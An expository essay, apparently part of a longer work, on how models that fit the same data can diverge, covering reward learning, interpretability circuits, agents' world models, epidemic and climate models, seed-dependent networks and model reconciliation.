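Different rewards can lead to identical behaviour for a harmless reason. Suppose one courier earns 10 for delivering a parcel, while another earns 4 for picking it up and 6 for delivering it, but has to return the 4 if they abandon it. Both couriers earn the same total on any given route, so they will make the same choices in any city. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this kind of change to a reward, called potential shaping, in 1999.

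Other ties matter when the available options change. Suppose an agent watches a doctor who may prescribe any dose from 0 to 5 and always prescribes 5. The doctor may want to benefit patients as much as possible, or may want to sell as much of the drug as possible. The agent could not learn which from a million more prescriptions under the same dose limit. If the clinic then allows a dose of 8, which the doctor knows is toxic, a doctor with the first goal would still prescribe 5, while a doctor with the second would prescribe 8.

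In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged. Perfect choices reveal only which action is best. If a person chooses better actions more often, but not always, their choices reveal more, because the frequencies also show how much better one action is than another. Even these frequencies leave some ambiguity, including potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards recommend the same behaviour where the agent will use them, but rewards that agree in the environment where they were learned may disagree in another.

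These results assume that the observer knows how the person turns goals into choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is a rule for turning rewards into actions. The doctor's prescriptions fit a perfect planner paired with a reward for prescribing exactly those doses. They also fit a planner that always chooses the action with the lowest reward, paired with the opposite reward, or a planner that follows habit, with no reward at all.

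Watching the doctor in more settings does not help, because an observer can extend each of these explanations to cover whatever the doctor does next. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such degenerate explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one, since they need little more than a description of the behaviour. They argue, less formally, that a realistic account of human values and biases would be longer. People understand each other's goals because they make assumptions about human nature, and a machine that learns from behaviour needs some of those assumptions too.

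### Inferring a network's mechanism from its activity

Working out how a neural network operates should be easier, since researchers can read and change any number inside it. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a particular behaviour by itself.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such explanations are unique, using networks small enough to check every circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, had learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed the function perfectly, and each could be read, on average, as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates.

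They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested the matches with interchange interventions, which replace neurons' values with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons. Interventions can therefore single out one explanation only if the rival explanations predict different results.

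As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but they ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why.

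*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a smaller example of how redundancy creates a tie. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one with only B. Choosing the smallest circuit does not break the tie, because the two are the same size and play identical roles.

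If we now set A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A, so the only explanation left contains both. More interventions like these can reduce the number of explanations that predict every result exactly, and can never increase it. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will rule explanations out.

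Similar redundancy occurs in real language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small models on two-step questions. In one riddle, for example, the first step leads to Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the answer is the villain, Scar. He selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their values with those from the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba, in the riddle) to the correct one. He tried all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that one to eight neurons were enough to cause the switch. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause it. These counts are based on the model's scores for the two answers, and he did not check whether the separate subsets also change the answer the model writes.

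Another of his experiments shows how an intervention can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. However, giving the 12 neurons their values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The zeroing result alone had made it look as though the neurons contained knowledge of capitals.

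Different circuits can carry out the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with one group of words generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method did detect a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules. The copying circuits therefore probably differ because there are several ways to outline one redundant computation. This does not apply to the XOR network, whose explanations included different algorithms.

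In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. A frequent pattern was calling a circuit "the" mechanism after showing only that changing it changes the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions behind such conclusions, such as that the circuit includes every causal pathway and that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant one.

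### What a robust agent must have learned

Some theorems show that an agent that performs well in enough situations must contain a model of the world, which an observer can extract from its choices. These results seem to offer a way around the problem that many models can fit the same data.

Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient will recover and wins 1 if it is right. It knows that a referee gives the patient the drug with probability q and otherwise sets the result to "not recovered". In the graph X → Y → Z, the chance of recovery is 0.74q, so the agent should start betting on recovery when q passes about 0.68. In X ← Y → Z, the chance is 0.5q, so betting on recovery is never better. If the agent always chooses the bet with the better odds, an observer can work out what the drug does from the value of q at which the agent switches.

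*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this idea into a general theorem. For almost all decision problems that meet its conditions, the agent's best choices under every local intervention, and every random mixture of them, determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's payoff. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing its value or adding 2 to it. If the agent's choices earn slightly less than the best possible payoff, a shortfall called regret, they determine only an approximate model. This model may miss weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find choices with low regret.

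The conditions are demanding. The agent has to do well after interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, though it is allowed to know which intervention took place. Its decision also must not affect the other variables, which is true when it places a bet but not when it treats a patient. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites work by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

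The theorem does not imply that training a capable agent on the clinic's records would give it a causal model. When q is 0.8, the chance of recovery is 59% in one graph and 40% in the other, so whichever bet the agent makes is wrong in one of them, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.18 or 0.20. The records don't determine which graph is true, so no agent trained on them alone can be sure of betting well. Richens and Everitt likewise conclude that if the training data don't identify the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't adapt to all the changes.

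### New goals in a familiar environment

A second theorem concerns an agent that pursues many goals in a single environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that sees the complete state of its surroundings. The observer offers it a choice between two goals: try an action n times and get a certain result at most k times, or get it more than k times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which it changes its mind reveals the probability P of that result. The error of the observer's estimate P̂ satisfies

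|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate can fall below the best possible rate. If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, goals of length 51 determine P to within 0.1, and goals of length 5,001 determine it to within 0.01. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that no one can infer anything about these probabilities from its choices.

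The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The extracted model was accurate on average, although the agent failed completely at some goals. But the agent had learned from records of random actions, which amount to a randomised trial of every action. The results of those actions could therefore already be identified from its data, which is not true of the clinic's records.

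Richens and colleagues also show that this agent may know less about causes than one that adapts to new environments. Suppose each state includes two related variables. An agent can predict how every action changes both, and pursue any goal perfectly, without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know this only if somebody intervened directly on one of them.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several of these conditions by requiring good performance only on average and allowing agents that act partly at random. When some of the state is hidden, different underlying systems can look identical on all the goals, so good performance is no longer enough to identify how the environment works. Good performance still requires a memory that separates histories with clearly different futures. The paper also shows that knowing the probable results of every action does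 not generally settle what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

He observes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent makes distinctions its goals don't require. An agent that has only chosen among doses 0 to 5 can perform perfectly whether it believes model A or model B, so its success at those doses doesn't show whether to trust it with dose 8.

### Settling a particular case

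An agent can often find out whether more records would help before it collects them. It can generate a large artificial dataset from one model, fit the rival to it, then swap the models and repeat. If the rival always fits worse by some amount per record, enough real records will separate the two, and the size of the gap shows how many are needed. If the rival fits just as well however large the artificial dataset becomes, more data of that kind won't separate them. Where algebra is feasible, it is more reliable than simulation, because a fitting program can also fail for numerical reasons.

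When two models fit the data equally well, an AI system should first look for information that already exists. For the two graphs of drug, marker and recovery, the time of each event may be enough to choose between them. If the doctor prescribed the drug before anyone measured the marker, the result can't have influenced the prescription, though the doctor may have noticed some other sign of the same condition. Records that name the hospitals or cover a change in the treatment rules may also contain the variation that the identification theorems require.

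If nothing of this kind exists, someone has to change the conditions. Researchers can assign the drug at random in a trial, and an observer who wants to know a doctor's goal can see what the doctor does when the clinic allows new doses or changes how it pays for them. To choose between models A and B, the agent needs either results from doses above 5 or reliable knowledge of how similar drugs behave at those doses.

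## How far well-fitting models diverge in use

Two epidemic models that fit the same case counts can imply different actions, and the size of the difference is easy to calculate.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Let s and i be the shares that are susceptible and infected, β the daily rate at which an infected person infects others while everyone is still susceptible, and γ the daily rate of recovery:

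ds/dt = −β × i × s

di/dt = β × i × s − γ × i

At the start s is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate β − γ. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) points out that early case counts reveal this difference but not the two rates separately. If the difference is 0.2 per day, infections double every three and a half days. Both β = 0.3 with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.6 with γ = 0.4 fit that growth.

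To find the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time, and write R for β/γ:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R × s)

Integrating from the start, where s = 1 and i is almost 0, gives

i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R

Infections peak when new cases balance recoveries, which happens at s = 1/R. Substituting this value gives

peak = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

| | Rates 0.3 and 0.1 | Rates 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
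| R | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average time a person stays infectious | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| Largest share infected at once | 30% | 6% |
| Growth rate if a city halves β at the start | +0.05 a day | −0.1 a day |

If the first pair of rates were true, a city that had planned its hospitals around the second pair would have a fifth of the beds it needed. Halving transmission would end the epidemic under the second pair but only slow it under the first.

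D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with the SIR model and fitted the same model to the early data. Changing only the starting guess for the infectious period produced forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. Because the model was correct, the disagreement came entirely from the limits of the early data.

More case counts would eventually distinguish the two pairs, because the epidemic slows as it runs out of susceptible people. Once 5% of the population has been infected, the growth rate is 0.185 under the first pair and 0.17 under the second. A change in how many people get tested could easily hide that difference. It would be quicker to follow a few dozen patients and see whether they stay infectious for ten days or two and a half.

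### Networks that differ only in their random numbers

D'Amour and colleagues used the epidemic to introduce a wider claim about machine learning. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data (taken from the same source as the training set but kept back for testing) but behave differently in use. They distinguish this from another kind of failure, in which the wrong behaviour improves a model's score on the training data. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, so a network trained on photos of moles to diagnose skin cancer may learn to look for the ink. Other networks trained on those photos should learn the same thing and fail in the same way when the ink is missing, whereas underspecification should cause identically trained networks to fail by different amounts.

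To test this, the researchers trained each system repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and other random parts of training. They checked that the trained versions scored nearly the same on held-out data, then ran stress tests in conditions the data had not covered.

| System | Versions | Spread on held-out data | Spread in the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
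| ResNet-50, which labels photographs | 50 | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% on heavily pixelated photographs, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images | 30 | 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | 46.2% on photographs with altered contrast, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, a language model, judging how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human judgements of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of its gender associations with the share of women in each job, 0.3 to 0.7 |
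| BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | Accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | The same correlation, 0.26 to 0.51 |

Networks can be equally accurate on average and still be wrong about different pictures, which matters to anyone who has to act on one answer. Pixelating photographs produced one of the largest spreads in accuracy, while brightening them produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was 0.2 points. Yet pairs of ResNets gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with about 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

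Ten versions of a network that detects eye disease had similar accuracy on types of camera seen in training, but their accuracy varied more on a new type. The new-camera test used only 287 images, but chance would not readily explain the extra variation. Ten versions of a network for skin conditions also varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance could explain this for most skin types, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

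A health-records example from D'Amour and colleagues shows more clearly how the differences arise. The system predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. Hospitals do routine blood tests in the morning and test sicker patients at other hours too, so the time of a test reflects both the patient's condition and the hospital's timetable. The researchers trained 15 versions, using three types of network, and got similar scores. When they shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out data, so the system could be accurate without relying on the timetable.

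Like the choice of seed, the choice of inputs can be arbitrary. People often inherit certain genetic variants together, so a program that predicts a trait from DNA usually keeps one variant from each such group. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that kept different variants. All did about equally well on British people, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, so a predictor's rank in one population was a poor guide to its rank in the other.

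These experiments underestimate the problem because changing the random seed explores only a few of the models that would fit the data. They also test predictions, and none except the simulated epidemic followed a decision through to its result.

### Survival after prostate cancer

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) looked for versions of a model that fit the data equally well, in a case where doctors might consult the model. They used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Their method was XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

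Some of the learned relationships made no medical sense. With everything else held fixed, predicted survival sometimes rose with the cancer's stage or the level of a tumour marker. The researchers surveyed five clinicians and settled on nine features, including age and stage, that should only lower the chance of survival as they increase. They then trained a second model that had to obey this rule.

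Both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning each ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time. Vallon and colleagues also trained pairs of models on samples of between 100 and 8,000 patients. As the samples grew, the difference between the models' predictions shrank at first and then levelled off, while their accuracy stayed the same in all but the smallest samples. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge did reduce accuracy.

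In a further experiment, six clinicians saw which features had most influenced each model's prediction for a patient, and chose the prediction they thought better. The more these features differed between the two models, the more often the clinicians chose the constrained model's prediction. This is evidence that experts can see the difference, but not that the constrained model leads to better care. The study did not test either model at a new hospital or use one to choose a treatment. Requiring predicted survival to fall with stage also does not make a model causal, so it could still be wrong about whether surgery or radiation would help a particular man more.

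Explanations can differ even when predictions are similar. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the initial weights. Networks with similar accuracy could produce contradictory explanations of the same applicant's result. The advice a person refused a loan gets on how to qualify might therefore depend on the random initial weights. Combining networks made the explanations more consistent, but consistent explanations can still misstate what would change the outcome.

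### Climate models that agree about the past

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth eventually warms if carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays doubled. Climate sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the generation of models that informed the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), though most of these models reproduce the warming since the nineteenth century fairly well.

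A simple energy balance shows how. Greenhouse gases heat the planet, while aerosols, tiny particles that come largely from pollution, cool it by reflecting sunlight. If F is the net heating in watts per square metre, then roughly

warming so far = F / (λ + κ)

Here λ is the extra heat the Earth radiates for each degree of warming, and κ is the heat the deep ocean absorbs. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts, and in the long run the ocean stops absorbing heat, so the sensitivity is 3.9/λ. Suppose κ is 0.7 and greenhouse gases have added 3.8 watts so far.

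| | Less sensitive model | More sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 2.5 °C | 4 °C |
| λ | 1.56 | 0.98 |
| Cooling by aerosols | 1.1 watts | 1.8 watts |
| Net heating | 2.7 watts | 2.0 watts |
| Warming so far | 1.2 °C | 1.2 °C |
| Further warming if countries eliminate the aerosols | 0.5 °C | 1.1 °C |

A government that wants to clean up the air needs the information in the last row, which the temperature record so far does not provide. Real climate models show the same trade-off. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl compared models that had simulated the twentieth century and found that their net heating differed by a factor of two, with less heating in the more sensitive models.

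Manski advised giving policymakers every credible model's forecast. The IPCC instead used other evidence to decide how much weight the models deserved. It combined studies of clouds and other feedbacks with the record of past warming and evidence from ancient climates, and concluded that climate sensitivity is probably between 2.5 and 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. For its warming projections, it combined a simpler model based on this assessment with model results adjusted to match observed warming, so the most sensitive models counted for less than in a plain average.

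Recent warming and ancient climates both help distinguish between the models. Aerosol cooling has changed relatively little worldwide since about 1980, while greenhouse gases have kept increasing. If the gases added 1.2 watts over a few decades and aerosols stayed constant, the less sensitive model in the table would warm by about 0.5 °C and the more sensitive one by 0.7 °C. Ancient climates provide a stricter test. Jiang Zhu and colleagues reported in 2021 that CESM2, a model with a sensitivity above 5 °C, simulated the last ice age as more than 11 °C colder than the preindustrial period. That is much colder than the geological evidence allows.

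### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used the same method to predict both Neptune and Vulcan. By the mid-1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from its predicted position, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's width. Le Verrier assumed Newton's law of gravity was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the error. In Berlin in September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at that part of the sky and found Neptune within one degree of the prediction.

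Le Verrier was much less accurate about the planet's distance and mass. He put it about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, instead of 30, and gave it about twice its real mass. A heavier planet further out would have pulled on Uranus in nearly the same way during the years on record. The data nearly determined Neptune's direction, which was all Galle needed, but left its mass and distance uncertain.

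Mercury's orbit rotates by about 574 arcseconds a century. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 531, which leaves 43. Le Verrier, who calculated the remainder as 38, proposed in 1859 that an unseen planet or a group of small bodies near the Sun caused it. Astronomers searched for the planet, which was named Vulcan, for decades and reported several sightings, but none were confirmed.

In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would produce the extra rotation of Mercury's orbit without a hidden planet if it weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. But the same change would also make the Moon's orbit rotate by about 137 extra arcseconds a century, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion soon ruled that out. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds a century without any adjustable number.

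Le Verrier's success with Uranus was a reason to try the same method on Mercury, but it could not establish whether a hidden mass or a different law of gravity explained Mercury's orbit. The rival explanations fit that orbit equally well but led to different predictions about what a telescope would find near the Sun and how the Moon would move. Similarly, the orbit transformers predicted positions without Newton's law.

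### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested how one such model, FourCastNet, handles a storm unlike any in its training data. They trained versions of it on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had no tropical cyclones of category 3, 4 or 5, the strongest categories. A third lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic, and a fourth only in the western Pacific.

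All the versions predicted global weather about equally well. But for category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, the version trained without any strong storms forecast much weaker ones. The versions trained without strong storms in just one ocean did better in that ocean than this version did, so the network could apply what it had learned in one region to another.

An emergency planner could not have told these versions apart by their overall scores. Training more networks on the data without strong storms and looking for disagreement would not help either, if they all make the same error. In this respect the storms are more like the ink on the skin pictures than the pixelated photographs. They are also like McCormick's pea networks, whose shared error was larger than their differences.

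Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading AI weather models, which usually beat a conventional physics-based forecast, did worse than it on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. AI models can be excellent at forecasting storms like those in their training data, but the physical equations have an advantage when the weather goes beyond those data, because they still apply there.

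### When accuracy rises together

The best evidence that ties are often harmless comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). They tested more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large networks, on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but by a predictable amount. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other after a standard rescaling, the models lay close to a straight line.

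| Training data | New data | Fit to a line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs | A fresh set collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large set of photographs | A fresh set collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras in other places | 0.881 for networks pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the rest |

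If models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on new data, a developer can choose the model with the best ordinary score and expect it to do best elsewhere too. The clearest exception was in tumour detection, where networks that were 95% accurate on tissue samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at a new one.

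This is compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found. Miller and colleagues compared models of widely varying quality, and a good model usually beats a poor one on both the original and the new data. D'Amour and colleagues compared models that scored within a fraction of a point of each other, where the trend across the whole range is little help in telling which is better. The accuracy trend also doesn't show whether the models make the same mistakes.

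Later work questions how far the lines can be trusted. Suppose a network recognises cows by the grass around them. If the new photographs also show cows on grass, the shortcut keeps working and the network's accuracy stays on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (ICLR 2026) argues that many popular tests contain no change that would make such a shortcut harmful. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse elsewhere. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such reversals in real-world data.

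An average can also hide groups of examples on which the models with the best ordinary scores do worst. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in the new data of several benchmarks, and some of those they found contained more than half of that data. A search through enough examples will find some such group by chance. The result is still credible because many of the groups had a recognisable theme and because, according to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated out examples that were simply hard to classify.

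Developers often have new data without the correct answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a check that needs only the rate at which pairs of networks agree. Across eight datasets, it found that when networks' accuracy on new data was linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, their rate of agreement was too, and when one relationship was weak, so was the other. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods of predicting accuracy on new data, found that current methods fail when the groups in the data differ in a strong but misleading correlation, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

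### Using a disagreement to correct the models

In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) make a stronger argument against accepting ties. If two models often give substantially different probabilities, the people on whom they disagree form a group large enough to check. At least one of the models must be wrong about that group's average, and correcting that error makes the model more accurate.

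Suppose two models predict recovery for 1,000 patients. For 200 of them, the first gives a 70% chance and the second gives 40%. If 45% of the 200 recover, the first model is 25 points too high. Subtracting 25 points from its predictions for these patients lowers its average squared error by 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125. The two models now differ by only 5 points on this group. The procedure then repeats with another large group on which the models disagree, separating cases where the first model is higher from those where it is lower. Every correction reduces an error that cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, and it ends only when substantial disagreements are rare.

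In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on five datasets about topics such as income, credit and reoffending. Each pair of models began with similar accuracy, but their predictions differed by more than 20 points for at least 5% of people. The procedure finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800, and disagreement nearly always fell to zero.

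Researchers keep finding equally accurate models that disagree. Roth and colleagues explain that training normally searches within one class of models, such as networks of a certain design. Several models may tie for best in that class, but a corrected model outside it can be more accurate than any of them.

Roth and colleagues promise that models will agree, but models can agree without being true. If it rains on half of all days, the outcomes fit a model that gives every day a 50% chance of rain, and they also fit a world in which each day's weather was fixed in advance at random. Two forecasters who both say 50% have nothing to reconcile, whichever is true. When several models need reconciling, the order can also affect the final error. On one dataset, Behzad and colleagues got a final squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another.

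The procedure's larger limitation is that it needs outcomes for the people on whom the models disagree, from a sample that represents the population of interest. Models A and B disagree only about doses that have no outcome data, so the procedure cannot correct either one. Likewise, two networks could agree about every ordinary photograph after reconciliation and still differ about pixelated ones.

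Behzad and colleagues extend the method to treatment effects, but they must assume that similar patients sometimes get the treatment and sometimes don't, and that no unrecorded factor influences both treatment and outcome. The clinic example has such a factor, so reconciling two estimates could make them agree on the wrong effect.

### Finding out whether a tie matters

Developers have little excuse for leaving large disagreements between models unresolved when decisions resemble those on record and outcomes arrive soon. A bank that predicts missed payments, for example, can reconcile its models every month. For a new hospital or a new camera, an accuracy line from similar changes in the past is useful evidence if the developer also checks the groups who could be harmed. When the action itself changes the system, as with a higher dose, cleaner air or a lockdown, neither an accuracy line nor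 reconciling models on the old data helps much in predicting the result.

Most studies so far measure accuracy, but an agent needs data on how often equally good models would recommend different actions and which recommendations turn out better. To find out for its own decisions, a hospital network could train 50 versions of a model with equal scores on held-out records and run them at several hospitals without showing doctors the results. If the versions nearly always recommended the same action, choosing among them would matter little, although they could still share an error.

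If the versions disagreed about a prediction, such as whether a patient would develop kidney injury, the hospitals could wait to see which were right. Waiting would not settle disagreements about treatment, because the hospitals would not see how each patient would have done on the other treatment. They could instead run a randomised trial limited to consenting patients for whom the versions disagreed and doctors were unsure which treatment was better. This would focus the trial on patients whose care depends on the choice of model.

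## Whether the true model is among the candidates

A trial could show which of 50 versions of a model gives the best advice, but all 50 might be wrong. The main guarantees for averaging and for worst-case rules assume that one of the candidates is true. Averaging gives the best expected payoff only if the prior is right, and a prior that leaves out the true model can't be right. The guardrail that keeps a set of plausible theories is reliable only if the set includes the true theory at the start, and Scientist AI needs a language that can express that theory.

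Suppose that in the dose example the true model is a third one, C, which agrees with model A up to dose 7 but predicts that dose 8 is toxic. The agent cautiously tries dose 6 first. The patient benefits, as model A predicts, so the agent rules out B, concludes that A is true and gives the next patient dose 8. Its only mistake was to assume that A and B were the only possibilities. Testing dose 8 directly would not have required that assumption, since it measures the payoff of dose 8 whichever model is true.

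### Closed, complete and open sets

The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three cases in a 1994 textbook. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, summarise them roughly as follows:

- Closed: one of the candidates is true, though nobody knows which. The exploding bandit was a closed problem, because its programmers drew the hidden list from the 1,024 that the agent considered.
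- Complete: a true model exists outside the list. The analyst has a fuller model in mind but uses simpler ones because they are easier to compute or explain.
- Open: the true model is not on the list, and the analyst can't write it down for lack of time, knowledge or computing power.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, regards scientific discovery as generally open. But standard software for model averaging assumes the closed case, according to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024). *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that many experimental design methods that are supposed to be robust to mistaken assumptions also assume the closed case.

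Outside the closed case, averaging normally ends up giving all its weight to the candidate closest to the truth. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(outcome | truth) × log(P(outcome | truth) / P(outcome | model))

The candidate closest to the true model may still be far from it. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, stress that a posterior probability does not measure this distance, because a model can have a high posterior probability just because the other candidates are worse. The glucose model that the Model Discovery Agent favoured is an example.

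### Unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford's reading of the history of science suggests that the true theory is normally missing from the candidates scientists consider. Mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to its present form, and at each stage the evidence also supported later theories that nobody had yet thought of. Stanford infers, by what he calls a "new induction", that today's scientists are probably overlooking alternatives too. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill similarly thought that for any hypothesis that fits the facts, there were probably a thousand others, equally possible, that human minds are ill-equipped to conceive.

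*Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* presents the argument as a threat to reasoning by elimination, in which a scientist lists the possible theories, rules out all but one, and accepts that one. General relativity could explain all the data Newton had, but nobody had thought of it until the twentieth century.

Stanford concedes that history offers only fallible evidence. Some critics reply that individual scientists may miss an alternative that the scientific community as a whole would find. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) argues that there are fewer serious alternatives than Stanford fears, because a new theory also has to be consistent with the evidence for neighbouring theories. This argument applies best to subjects like physics, where theories constrain each other tightly, and less well to questions like a new drug's effect at high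 doses, where there are fewer such constraints.

It is often harmless for an agent's candidates to exclude the true model. The agent needs a candidate that is approximately right about the effects of the actions it is considering. Newton's theory is false, for example, but it is accurate enough for building bridges and predicting tides. However, leaving out the true model can distort the probabilities the agent assigns to the remaining candidates.

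### A fair coin and two biased models

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show this with a fair coin. An agent considers only two models, which put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Both are wrong by the same amount, and the agent starts by thinking them equally probable.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the odds therefore move up or down by ln 1.5 = 0.405 with every flip:

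log odds = 0.405 × (heads − tails)

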